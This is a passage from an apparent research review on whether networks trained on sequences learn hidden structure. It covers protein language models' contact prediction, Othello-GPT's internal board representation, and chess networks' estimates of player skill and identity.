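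### The categorical Jacobian

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, removed the regression altogether. Their method, the categorical Jacobian, changes one residue at a time and measures the effect on the network's predictions everywhere else. They applied it to ESM-2, a later family of models with between 8 million and 15 billion parameters. The calculation is

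*J*(*i*, *a*; *j*, *b*) = *z*ⱼ(*b*), with residue *i* changed to *a*, − *z*ⱼ(*b*), with the original sequence

where *z*ⱼ(*b*) is the logit for amino acid *b* at position *j*, meaning the raw score that the network later converts into a probability. A large value means that changing residue *i* strongly affects which amino acid the network expects at *j*. The result has the same form as the couplings of a Potts model, with a 20-by-20 table for every pair of positions. Applied to a Potts model, the calculation returns the model's own couplings.

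Several corrections turn these tables into a contact map. Zhang and colleagues centre the values around zero and average the effect of *i* on *j* with that of *j* on *i*. They reduce each table to a single score *m*ᵢⱼ in the same way as for a Potts model, then apply the average product correction:

corrected score = *m*ᵢⱼ − (sum of row *i* × sum of column *j*) / (sum of the whole map)

If row *i* adds up to 20, column *j* to 30 and the whole map to 1,000, the expected background is 20 × 30 / 1,000 = 0.6, and subtracting it reduces a score of 1.0 to 0.4. This correction keeps a position from dominating the map merely because it responds to everything.

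The top *L*/2 long-range contact predictions from the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 had an average precision of 0.80 on 1,431 proteins. A linear model fitted to alignments, closely related to the Potts model, scored 0.67. All the proteins came from families with more than 1,000 known sequences, which favours any method that relies on evolutionary information. Zhang and colleagues also used a looser definition of contact, counting two residues as touching if their central carbon atoms were within 10 ångströms of each other.

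ESM-2's built-in contact head, a small component trained on known contacts, scored 0.87 on the same proteins. ESMFold, which predicts complete three-dimensional structures, adds a large component trained on known structures to ESM-2, so its accuracy doesn't measure what ESM-2 learned from sequences alone. The categorical Jacobian is better evidence of that because neither pretraining ESM-2 nor calculating the Jacobian uses known structures.

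### Physics or stored statistics?

A model could predict contacts because it learned how physical forces fold a chain, or because it stored patterns from related proteins. Zhang and colleagues argue that it stored patterns. ESM-2 does better on proteins with more relatives in its training data, which would be surprising if it had learned general physics.

They also tested 18 isoforms, alternative versions of a protein made from the same gene, that lacked part of a folded region. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two of the normal protein's helices. ESMFold still predicted that the rest would fold almost exactly as it does in the complete protein, with an average difference of 0.81 ångströms. That shape is unlikely because it would expose a patch of water-repelling residues that the missing helices normally cover. AlphaFold2, which uses alignments and learned from known structures, made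 the same mistake. However, nobody had measured the real shapes of these isoforms, so the evidence that the predictions are wrong is indirect.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether ESM-2 needs to recognise the whole protein. They hid everything except two 11-residue segments that the model had predicted to touch, then gradually revealed the residues beside them. For segments close together in the chain, half the pairs regained their predicted contact with about 16 extra residues on each side. Revealing neighbouring residues was about three times as effective as revealing residues at random. In one starch-binding protein, the prediction was absent with 13 extra residues on each side and fully restored with 14.

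These sudden jumps suggest that ESM-2 recognises short patterns, or motifs, and has stored which ones tend to touch. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that the model also stores complete folds, because the revealed stretches might sometimes have been enough to identify the whole protein.

### Testing proteins without close matches in the training data

If a model relies on stored patterns, it will score better on proteins that resemble its training data. Thorstenson collected 553 protein structures published after ESM-2's training data and removed those whose sequences closely matched entries in a large protein database. Only 56 remained, and 39 were long enough to test. He used 10 to choose the most informative attention heads and evaluated the models on the other 29.

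With the categorical Jacobian, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 had a precision of 0.733 on a sample of the proteins that Zhang and colleagues used, but 0.369 on the 29 new proteins. A simple average of its ten best attention heads did better on the new proteins, at 0.459. Across the two methods, precision fell by 30 to 36 percentage points.

Thorstenson treats this fall as an upper limit on how much training overlap had raised the earlier scores. The new proteins may also be harder, and the two sets used different atoms to define a contact, so these differences could account for part of the fall. The filter removed only proteins that matched a database entry at half or more of their residues over most of their length. More distant relatives could remain, so the result does not show how well the model would do on a completely unfamiliar family. A precision near 0.46 is still far higher than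 random guessing would give, so memory of near-identical proteins cannot fully explain the model's performance.

### Renaming the amino acids

Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether language models find contacts the same way Potts models do. They renamed the amino acids consistently across every sequence in a family. In the example with K and E, changing every K to W and every E to G would leave the counts at 45, 45, 5 and 5, so the mutual information would not change. Batra and Keluskar prove that a Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment must give the same contacts, provided its settings treat all amino acids alike and gaps keep their own symbol.

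They compared each model's top *L*/2 predicted contacts before and after the change. With all 20 letters renamed at random, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 kept an average of 1.5% of its original contacts, about what chance would produce. When letters were swapped only within groups of similar amino acids, such as the positively charged lysine and arginine, it kept 65.5%. Five of the 20 amino acids had no similar partner, so their letters stayed the same. The Potts model's predictions did not change.

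The type of substitution affects ESM-2's contact predictions even when the number of altered residues is the same. In one protein, cytochrome *c*, ESM-2 kept about 70% of its predicted contacts after 76 of the 104 residues were swapped for similar amino acids. With random substitutions at the same 76 positions, it kept about 1%.

Renamed proteins look nothing like natural ones, and a network may fail on strange input for many reasons. Batra and Keluskar argue that strangeness cannot be the whole cause of the lost contacts, though the two were strongly related. They measured strangeness by how much the change lowered the probability ESM-2 assigned to each sequence. Under random renaming, this measure stopped rising once six of the 20 amino acids had changed, when the model still kept 0.354 of its contacts. Renaming all 20 reduced that to 0.015. When amino acids were swapped for similar ones,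 sequences became steadily less probable while most of the contacts survived.

This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a sequence can keep getting stranger after the probability measure has reached its minimum. The comparison is also uneven, because the Potts model is refitted to the renamed alignment while ESM-2 gets no further training. Batra and Keluskar tried to reduce this difference with MSA Transformer, which receives the entire renamed alignment as input. It kept 0.147 of its contacts under random renaming and 0.536 under similar swaps. But it was also trained on natural sequences, and the researchers acknowledge that a model trained on renamed sequences might pass.

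The test is therefore good evidence that ESM-2 does not calculate contacts from patterns of variation alone, regardless of which letters represent the amino acids. It does not show that ESM-2 failed to learn coevolution, because the model could have stored during training which amino acids tend to occur together in particular motifs. That would fit the findings of Zhang and colleagues, since renaming the letters would make the stored motifs unrecognisable.

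The sample was also small, with nine proteins of 51 to 164 residues, and the team could check predictions against known structures for only two. On ubiquitin, precision fell from 0.737 to 0.053 after random renaming. On the other, protein G, even swaps between similar amino acids preserved only 0.071 of the original contacts, so how well these swaps preserved contacts varied greatly between proteins.

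### Do larger protein models keep improving?

Contact prediction improves greatly as small models get larger, then levels off. Thorstenson applied the categorical Jacobian to ESM-2 models of several sizes, using the same 200 proteins. Precision was 0.234 with 8 million parameters, 0.733 with 650 million and 0.742 with 3 billion. On the 29 filtered proteins, the two larger models both scored 0.369. Predicting contacts by averaging attention heads gave the 3-billion-parameter model a lead over the 650-million one of about 2.8 points on the 200 proteins but only 0.4 on the filtered ones. He concludes that part of the larger model's advantage came from memorisation, though 29 proteins are too few to measure such a small difference reliably.

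Zhang and colleagues likewise report that the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model performed similarly to the 15-billion-parameter one. They suggest that the plateau may reflect the amount of information there is to store. If there are 20,000 protein families with an average length of 256 residues, and each residue has four contacts, then each family has 512 pairs in contact. Each pair needs a table of 400 couplings, for a total of about 4 billion numbers. This is close to the size at which ESM-2 stops improving much, but it is a rough estimate that treats one parameter as one stored coupling.

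Factors other than size also matter. ESM-1b has about as many parameters as the largest ESM-1, but it did better after its developers changed the design and training settings. ESM C, a successor to ESM-2, scored 0.787 on Thorstenson's 200 proteins with 600 million parameters, higher than the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. However, ESM C's training data was more recent, so it may have included more sequences similar to the test proteins.

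The training task may matter even more. ProGen2-xlarge has 6.4 billion parameters and predicts residues from left to right instead of filling gaps. Its best attention head reached a precision of only 0.193 on those proteins, compared with 0.678 for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. The models differ in other ways too, and ProGen2 may encode contacts in a form that these methods miss. But the result shows that contacts are not always easy to extract from a large model trained on protein sequences.

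Larger models also failed the renaming test. In a comparison of ESM-2 models on four proteins, those with more parameters better tolerated swaps between similar amino acids. But under random renaming, the model with 8 million parameters kept 4.2% of contacts, and the one with 3 billion kept 3.5%.

In *LC-SEPLM*, Wang, Kang and Cui (2026) trained the 150-million-parameter ESM-2 further on contacts from 500,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold. They then removed the contact-predicting component and tested the adapted model on sequences alone. It beat the original on all eight whole-protein tasks. The largest gain was in recognising distant evolutionary relatives, from 0.612 to 0.677, and the other gains were all below 0.01. However, better structural information does not always improve predictions of how mutations affect a protein.

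This suggests that the model had not learned all the useful structural information from masked prediction, at least at that size. But some of the gain may come from the extra training itself, because the comparison was with the original ESM-2, not a version given the same amount of further training without contact labels.

The model's mutation predictions got slightly worse. On ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of mutations' effects, the average correlation between the model's ranking and the measured ranking fell from 0.411 to 0.403. Wang, Kang and Cui suggest that contact labels mainly improve information about the whole protein, while the effect of a mutation often depends on local details. They adapted only one size of model, so their experiment does not show whether larger models predict mutations better or would gain as much from contact labels.

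## Do networks trained only on game moves track the board?

Board games, and Othello in particular, are a cleaner test than proteins of whether a network trained on sequences recovers the structure behind them. Researchers can check a protein model's predicted contacts only where someone has measured the protein's structure, whereas a short program can work out the full position in a game from the list of moves. A network trained on millions of random Othello games encodes nearly the whole board and uses it to predict legal moves. A network trained on far fewer expert games does this much less reliably, and there is little sign that such networks use what they encode about the board for new tasks.

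### Othello and Othello-GPT

Black and White play Othello on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns the enclosed discs over to their own colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

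A list of moves doesn't show the position directly, because discs can be turned over. A square outside the centre holds a disc if it appears in the list, but the disc's colour may depend on many later moves.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Li and colleagues gave it only sequences of squares, with no rules, no board and no labels for the players. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 real games, most of them between skilled players. For each position in games held back from training, they checked whether the network's most probable next move was legal. The synthetic version chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the version trained on real games 5.17% and an untrained network 93.29%.

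Memorising whole games can't explain the low error rate. The researchers built another training set of 20 million games in which Black never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The network trained on it still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

### Reading and editing the board

The 1.7% error reported earlier for non-linear probes came from the synthetic network. The lowest error on the championship network was 9.4%, so its internal board was noticeably less accurate.

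Li and colleagues edited the internal board by calculating how the activations would have to change for the probe to classify one disc as the other colour, then shifting them in that direction in small steps. A single edit was unlikely to last, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier in the game, which still reflect the real board. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each later layer. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves omitted.

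The average of 0.12 errors reported earlier was for 1,000 positions that could arise in play. For another 1,000 that could never arise, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No training game could have contained those positions, so the network can't have memorised the right answers for them.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

These probes left some doubt about whether the network tracked the board. Only the non-linear ones had worked well, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they might have computed the board themselves rather than reading it from the network.

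Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. Their linear probe classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is.

An opening shows why the labels matter. Li and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns. Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which encloses D5 and turns it black. White replies with C4, which encloses D4 and turns it white, but leaves D5 black and E4 white. Suppose the network stores a number for each disc, +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

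| Position | D5 | Number for D5 | E4 | Number for E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Black's C5, White to move | Black | −1 | White | +1 |
| After White's C4, Black to move | Black | +1 | White | −1 |

The number for D5 changes sign between the two positions, although the disc stays black. A linear probe for colour has to give that number the same weight in both positions, so if it gets one right it gets the other wrong. Adding a number for whose turn it is doesn't help, because the probe would have to multiply the two numbers, which a non-linear probe can do but a weighted sum can't. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" only needs the sign.

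The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit finding legal moves. After Black's C5, White can play C6 because D5 is black and E4 is white. With these labels, a single rule covers both players: C6 is legal if it is empty, D5 is yours and E4 is mine. The network would need two versions of the rule if it used "black" and "white" instead, and would have to keep track of whose turn it was.

On the synthetic network, the linear probe for mine, yours and empty was up to 99.6% accurate, while one for black, white and empty reached only 75%. A probe would score roughly that by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of each disc, since discs fill about 47% of squares on average. Nanda and colleagues' randomised control scored oddly low, at about 35%. They got 61.8% by always choosing the most common state of each square at that point in the game, and a well-fitted probe should at least come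 close to that.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. Its baseline includes the board as it would be if nobody turned a disc over, so a probe can't beat it just by detecting where the players placed their discs. On the original network, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. It must therefore be detecting the effects of turning discs over.

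Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply than Li and colleagues had. The linear probe gives a direction in the activations for each label, and they added a multiple of that direction at every layer. Changing a disc's colour this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. These results are strong evidence that the network uses the same directions to choose its moves.

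### Seven language models learn the game

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested whether Othello-GPT was an unusual case by repeating the training with seven existing language model designs, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2 and Mistral. After training on the full synthetic dataset, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%.

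The researchers also tested whether different models represent games in similar ways. They fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured how closely the mapped activations matched the second model's in direction, with 100% being a perfect match. Scores on synthetic games ranged from 73% to 97%.

Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence of an internal board than the earlier probes, but it is less direct. Two models could have similar activations because both encode the move number or the list of occupied squares. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on synthetic games. Yuan and Søgaard also did not edit the activations to see whether the shared features affect the moves. Their work does show that networks of very different designs can learn to make legal moves from sequences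 alone.

Their experiment also tested transfer from language to Othello by training each design both from random weights and from a version pretrained on text. The pretrained version made more illegal moves in 38 of 49 comparisons, which exclude the full synthetic dataset because every model did almost perfectly on it. With 200,000 synthetic games, for example, Llama-2 had an error rate of 16.9% from random weights and 33.4% after pretraining. Mistral was the main exception and usually did better with pretraining. The disadvantage of pretraining disappeared with enough games.

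### A board built from local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its internal board, then using that board to predict legal moves. This leaves open how the network carries out each step. Some researchers believe it relies on many local rules rather than a general procedure for playing Othello.

Othello-GPT has to work out the current position from all the moves more or less at once, whereas a person could replay them one at a time on a board. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this kind would need about 60 layers to update the board once for every move of a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight.

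The network seems to track the board by adding up many rough rules. One unit in an early layer activates when the latest move was A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It then pushes the internal board towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4, as if the player who just moved had enclosed the two discs between A4 and D4. The unit sometimes does this when those discs should not change, but later layers usually correct the error. It has no effect on the same pattern elsewhere on the board, where the network needs other units. Many later units also respond only to specific lines of discs that make one particular move legal.

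The network may also have shortcuts that bypass the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where every square was right with the first where all the legal moves were right. From about move 30 onwards, the network sometimes got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may not need to track every disc. But editing its internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so any shortcuts seem to work alongside the board rather than replace it.

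Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the network gave to illegal moves over whole games. It rose as games progressed, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the error rate of 0.01%, which counts only the most probable move. But a program that applied the rules exactly would give illegal moves no probability, so the result fits the idea that the network's rules are approximate.

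The same researchers trained linear probes that accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones, and told apart moves on an occupied square, moves that enclose nothing and moves out of turn. They also scored moves by how far the activations shift from one move to the next, without training on examples of illegal moves. This score ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They did not test whether the network itself uses either signal.

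A network that uses local rules can still have an internal board, because many rough rules can combine to produce an accurate one, and the edits show that the board affects the network's moves however it was built. The more serious objection is that rules tied to particular squares would be of little use on a larger board, whereas a person who understands enclosure can apply it anywhere. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats such cases as a matter of degree. On that account, a system has some understanding if it contains a model that captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions. Deep learning systems often meet this standard, but their understanding tends to be "fractured", spread over many pieces that each work locally instead of following from a few general principles.

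### Different routes to the same board

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that legal next moves are weak evidence that a network has recovered a game's structure. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven uses no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

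They proposed two tests that look further ahead. The first takes two different openings that lead to the same board. The same continuations are legal after both, so a network that tracks the board should accept the same ones. The second takes openings that lead to different boards and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are legal on one but not the other. A continuation counts as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. In the second test, precision is the share of the differences the network finds that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences it finds.

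| Othello network | Same board | Different boards, precision | Different boards, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic network's scores were close to perfect, which is some of the best evidence that it tracks the board. The championship network failed to treat identical boards alike. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its moves with other legal moves chosen at random, it completed 66% of games without an illegal move. When they replaced 10%, it completed only 5%. The synthetic network completed at least 96% even when they replaced half its moves.

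The same-board test may be too strict for a network trained on expert games. A pair of openings fails if the network rejects even one of 30 sampled continuations, and a legal but weak move could easily fall below the 1% threshold after one opening and not the other. The moves leading to a position can also give clues about who is playing, so a network that predicts human moves well might make different predictions for the same position reached by different routes. Neither point explains the illegal moves that followed the replacements.

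These results don't show whether the championship network did badly because its games were played by experts or because it had so few of them, nearly 180 times fewer than the synthetic network. Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that quantity matters a lot, since GPT-2 trained from random weights chose illegal moves 13.6% of the time after training on 200,000 synthetic games and less than 0.1% after training on the full set. Applying the tests of Vafa and colleagues to a network trained on 112,000 random games would help tell the two explanations apart.

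Vafa and colleagues found similar failures outside board games. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips between points in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was possible, and linear probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But on the test of different routes to the same state, the networks scored between 0.05 and 0.50. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid directions 99% of the time, but only 66% of the time when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the possible turn it had rated least likely. An accurate probe therefore doesn't show that a network has a coherent map or can cope with a small change to its task.

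### Using the board for a new task

The synthetic network passed those tests, but they only cover what its training rewarded, namely which moves are legal. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks rely on the underlying state when they learn a different task.

Their method gives every state, such as an Othello position, a random label of 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on a small sample of labelled sequences, record its predictions for new ones, and repeat the process with many different sets of labels. Because the labels are random, no prediction for an unseen position counts as correct, so the researchers look at how the network generalises. If it relies on the board, it should make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same position. Its predictions for different positions should not consistently match.

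In Othello, the networks relied more on which next moves were legal than on the board itself. Two boards can have quite different arrangements of discs and still allow the same moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards as alike. They had apparently kept the information that mattered for their original task, and did not use the rest of the board when they learned a new one. A simpler experiment used an object moving along a row of positions. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, networks generalised well from the true state when there were two or three positions but less well as the number grew, which suggests that complexity makes the problem worse.

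The 2025 tests don't contradict the probes or the edits, because they concern what the network draws on when fine-tuning gives it a different goal. A small fine-tuning dataset may not be enough to make the network use board information that it has, but that would still mean the board does not transfer easily. The difference between having this information and using it matters in practice, because Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did better on their test did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on the same state.

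### From an internal board to other skills

Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026), which studies networks trained on several versions of Othello with conflicting rules, defines it modestly as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. By that standard, the Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games has a world model. If the network must also use that state when it learns new tasks, the 2025 results are evidence that it lacks one.

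Some readers have drawn larger conclusions from the Othello work. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited it to support the claim that large language models build world models, which he linked to a qualified form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show the network learned a representation of the board that plays a role in its predictions. But it argues that calling this representation a world model does not justify attributing any broader understanding to the network.

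None of these experiments tests whether learning Othello improves any skill outside the game. Yuan and Søgaard measured transfer only from language to Othello, and the experiments with replaced moves and random labels still used Othello positions. An internal board shows that predicting moves can lead a network to represent and use facts that never appear in its data, but it is not evidence of spillover. To test for spillover, researchers could start a network from Othello-GPT's weights, train it on another game played on the same squares, and compare it with a network that started from random weights. If the Othello-trained network needed fewer games to reach the same rate of legal moves, that would show that something it learned from Othello was useful in another game, though only a closely related one.

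## Do chess networks model the people who played?

The synthetic Othello games consisted of random legal moves, so there were no players for a network to learn about. In games between people, beginners and experts often choose different moves in the same position, so a network trained to predict those moves would do better if it could estimate the players' strength. Chess networks seem to contain an estimate of skill and use it to choose their moves, although this estimate may describe the position more than the player who reached it.

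### Elo ratings

Most chess organisations and websites measure strength with the Elo system or something close to it. Ratings run from about 500 for beginners to about 3000 for the best professionals. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In the Elo system, a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76, close to the 75% win rate that *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses as a rule of thumb. Players gain points when they do better than expected and lose points when they do worse. Lichess, the website that supplied most of the games in the experiments below, uses a related system, Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable.

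### Why predicting moves rewards estimating skill

Suppose a collection of games contains several types of player. The best prediction of the next move is an average of what each type would do, weighted by the probability of that type given the game so far:

*P*(move | game) = Σ *P*(type | game) × *P*(move | type, game)

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, use the same kind of average for language models that learn from many writers.

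Take two equally common types, weak and strong. In some position, 20% of weak players and 60% of strong players make a certain move. Once a player has made it, the probability that the player is strong rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

Later the same player reaches a position where 30% of weak players and 80% of strong players make a particular move. If the first move matters only as evidence of strength, the best estimate of the probability that this player makes the second move is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.675. A network that ignored the first move would predict 0.55, and its average loss on whether the player makes the second move would be about 0.03 higher. This difference is small, but it recurs across millions of games.

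Training rewards a network for estimating the players' skill, but it doesn't guarantee that the network represents skill as a single quantity. The network could instead learn many separate links between early and later moves.

### Karvonen's chess networks

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) examines what networks learn from human games. Karvonen trained two networks from random weights on 16 million games from Lichess. The networks processed each game as text, predicting one character at a time. The text contained the moves but not the players' ratings.

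The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Karvonen put that level's rating at about 1300. The smaller network, with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, made legal moves 99.6% of the time and scored 46%. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks weren't just repeating memorised games.

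Karvonen first tested whether the networks represented the board internally. His linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of piece belonging to either player. They were 99.6% accurate on the larger network and 99.1% on the smaller one, compared with about 75% on networks with random weights. He then chose a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. Without this edit, about 41% of the network's moves were legal on a board with the piece removed. The edit raised this to 92% for the larger network and 90% for the smaller one, although it also made some other pieces less distinct.

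The Othello network trained on championship games tracked the board poorly. Karvonen suspected that it was trained on too few games, and his own dataset was more than 100 times as large. Judging by his results, human games can produce an accurate internal board, at least in chess. He did not test whether his networks treat identical positions alike when they are reached by different moves.

He also trained probes to estimate White's rating between turns 25 and 35. Their average error was 150 points, compared with 215 on a network with random weights. This was a weak test because most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900. He therefore trained a linear probe to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050, leaving out everyone in between. It was 90.5% accurate on the larger network and 88.6% on the smaller one. With random weights, the figures were 69.3% and 70.2%, so training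 the networks raised the probe's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Finally, Karvonen tested whether the networks use this information. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and treated the difference as a direction for skill. The table shows each network's score in 5,000 games against the weakest Stockfish when he added or subtracted a multiple of that direction.

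| Network and start of game | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drop after subtraction is the weaker evidence because many changes can make a network play badly, although Karvonen found that more than 98% of its moves remained legal. A meaningless change seems less likely to make the larger network score 2.6 times as well after a random start. He reported the best of the settings he tried, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

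### The player or the position?

Karvonen suggests that the networks play badly after random moves because they continue the game as weak players would. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as the work of weak players, which supports this explanation. If so, the networks could already play better, and adding the skill direction brings out part of that ability.

But the probe might be responding to the position. By turn 25, strong players have usually lost fewer pieces for nothing and have better-protected kings. The network encodes the board almost perfectly, so a probe could combine such features into an estimate of skill even if the network had no separate representation of the players. The games with random starts can't distinguish the two explanations, because random moves resemble weak play and also lead to poor positions. The edits to the skill direction can't distinguish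 them either, because adding that direction would make strong moves more likely even if it only meant "this position is typical of strong games".

A probe trained on the board alone would show how well the position predicts the rating. A more direct test would use pairs of games that reach the same position, one through good play and the other through mistakes by both sides that cancelled out. A network that models the players should rate the two games differently. Karvonen reported neither test. His results are good evidence that the networks represent something closely related to skill and use it to choose moves, but not that they represent the player separately from the board.

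### Networks that receive the rating

Several other chess networks reproduce play at different levels without having to infer anyone's skill. They learn what each type of player would do, and the user specifies which type is playing.

Maia, introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), predicts the next human move instead of looking for the best one. It consists of nine networks, each trained on games from one range of ratings. Their predictions are sometimes inconsistent. For example, they may predict that players at one level will find the right move and that slightly better players will miss it. Maia-2 is a single network that receives the position and the rating bands of both players. Tang and colleagues found that its predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with skill in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

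*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, which receives both players' ratings as blends of a "weak" vector for 500 and a "strong" one for 3000. A rating of 1500 becomes 60% weak and 40% strong. Maia-3, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar blend. On 884,049 Lichess positions, Maia predicted the human move 51.6% of the time, Maia-2 52.0%, Allie 55.7% and Maia-3 57.1%. GPT-3.5 reached 53.7%. OpenAI is not known to have trained it specifically for chess, though its training data may have included many games.

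Unlike Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3 also receive earlier moves or positions as input. Monroe and colleagues suggest that these can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses, so a network may still infer something about the player even when it is given the player's rating. The systems differ in too many other ways for these scores to show how much this history contributes.

A high rating as input doesn't guarantee strong play. When Allie's developers set its rating to 2500 and had it always choose its most probable move, it lost 75% of its games against people rated above 2400. It roughly matched 2500-rated opponents only after the developers also had it search possible future moves, searching more in positions where people would think longer.

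A network can also process the same position differently when only the rating changes. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) varied the rating given to an eight-layer version of Maia-3 from 700 to 2500. At each rating, he removed the attention heads one at a time and measured how much the network's score for a particular move changed. He then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by the total effect of removing its heads. If that effect is 3 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 6, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 also rises to 3, the average becomes 4, even though the effect in layer 2 is unchanged.

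Litman concentrated on forks, moves that attack the enemy king and queen at once. As the rating rose, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It increased at each of the 18 steps of 100 rating points. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount across the rating range, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks.

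Greater confidence in good moves can't fully explain the shift, because the average depth also rose by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders that became less probable at higher ratings. It is also unclear whether the network looks further ahead, since puzzles with checkmate in one, two or three moves produced similar shifts. Litman's main results come from one size of Maia-3, and they concern how a network uses a rating it is given, not whether it can infer one.

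### Recognising individual players

A person's chess moves can reveal their identity as well as their skill. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise players, using 63.7 million games by 16,181 people. The network converts each game into a list of 512 numbers, and training makes the lists from one player's games more similar to each other than to anyone else's. To identify someone, the network averages the lists from 100 of their games and finds the candidate with the closest average. The table compares the network with a simple method that uses only the first five moves available from each game.

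| Games and candidates | Network | Five-move method |
|---|---|---|
| Whole games, 2,844 players | 98% | 93% |
| From move 15, 2,844 players | 86% | 24% |
| From move 15, 41,184 players | 54% | 8% |
| From move 15, 2,157 top online players | 31% | 4% |

Most of the success with whole games doesn't require a subtle model of style, because people repeat their favourite openings. The 86% accuracy from move 15 onward is more interesting, and differences in skill can't explain all of it. Accuracy was 92.6% among players with similar ratings around 1900, though there were fewer players to choose from.

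Openings may still matter after move 15, because they lead to characteristic positions. For the top players, the network's averages grouped people by their favourite first moves, even though those moves weren't in its input. When the researchers split one player's games as White by first move, the two averages were about as far apart as the averages of different players. As with Karvonen's skill probe, part of the apparent model of the person may be information about the position.

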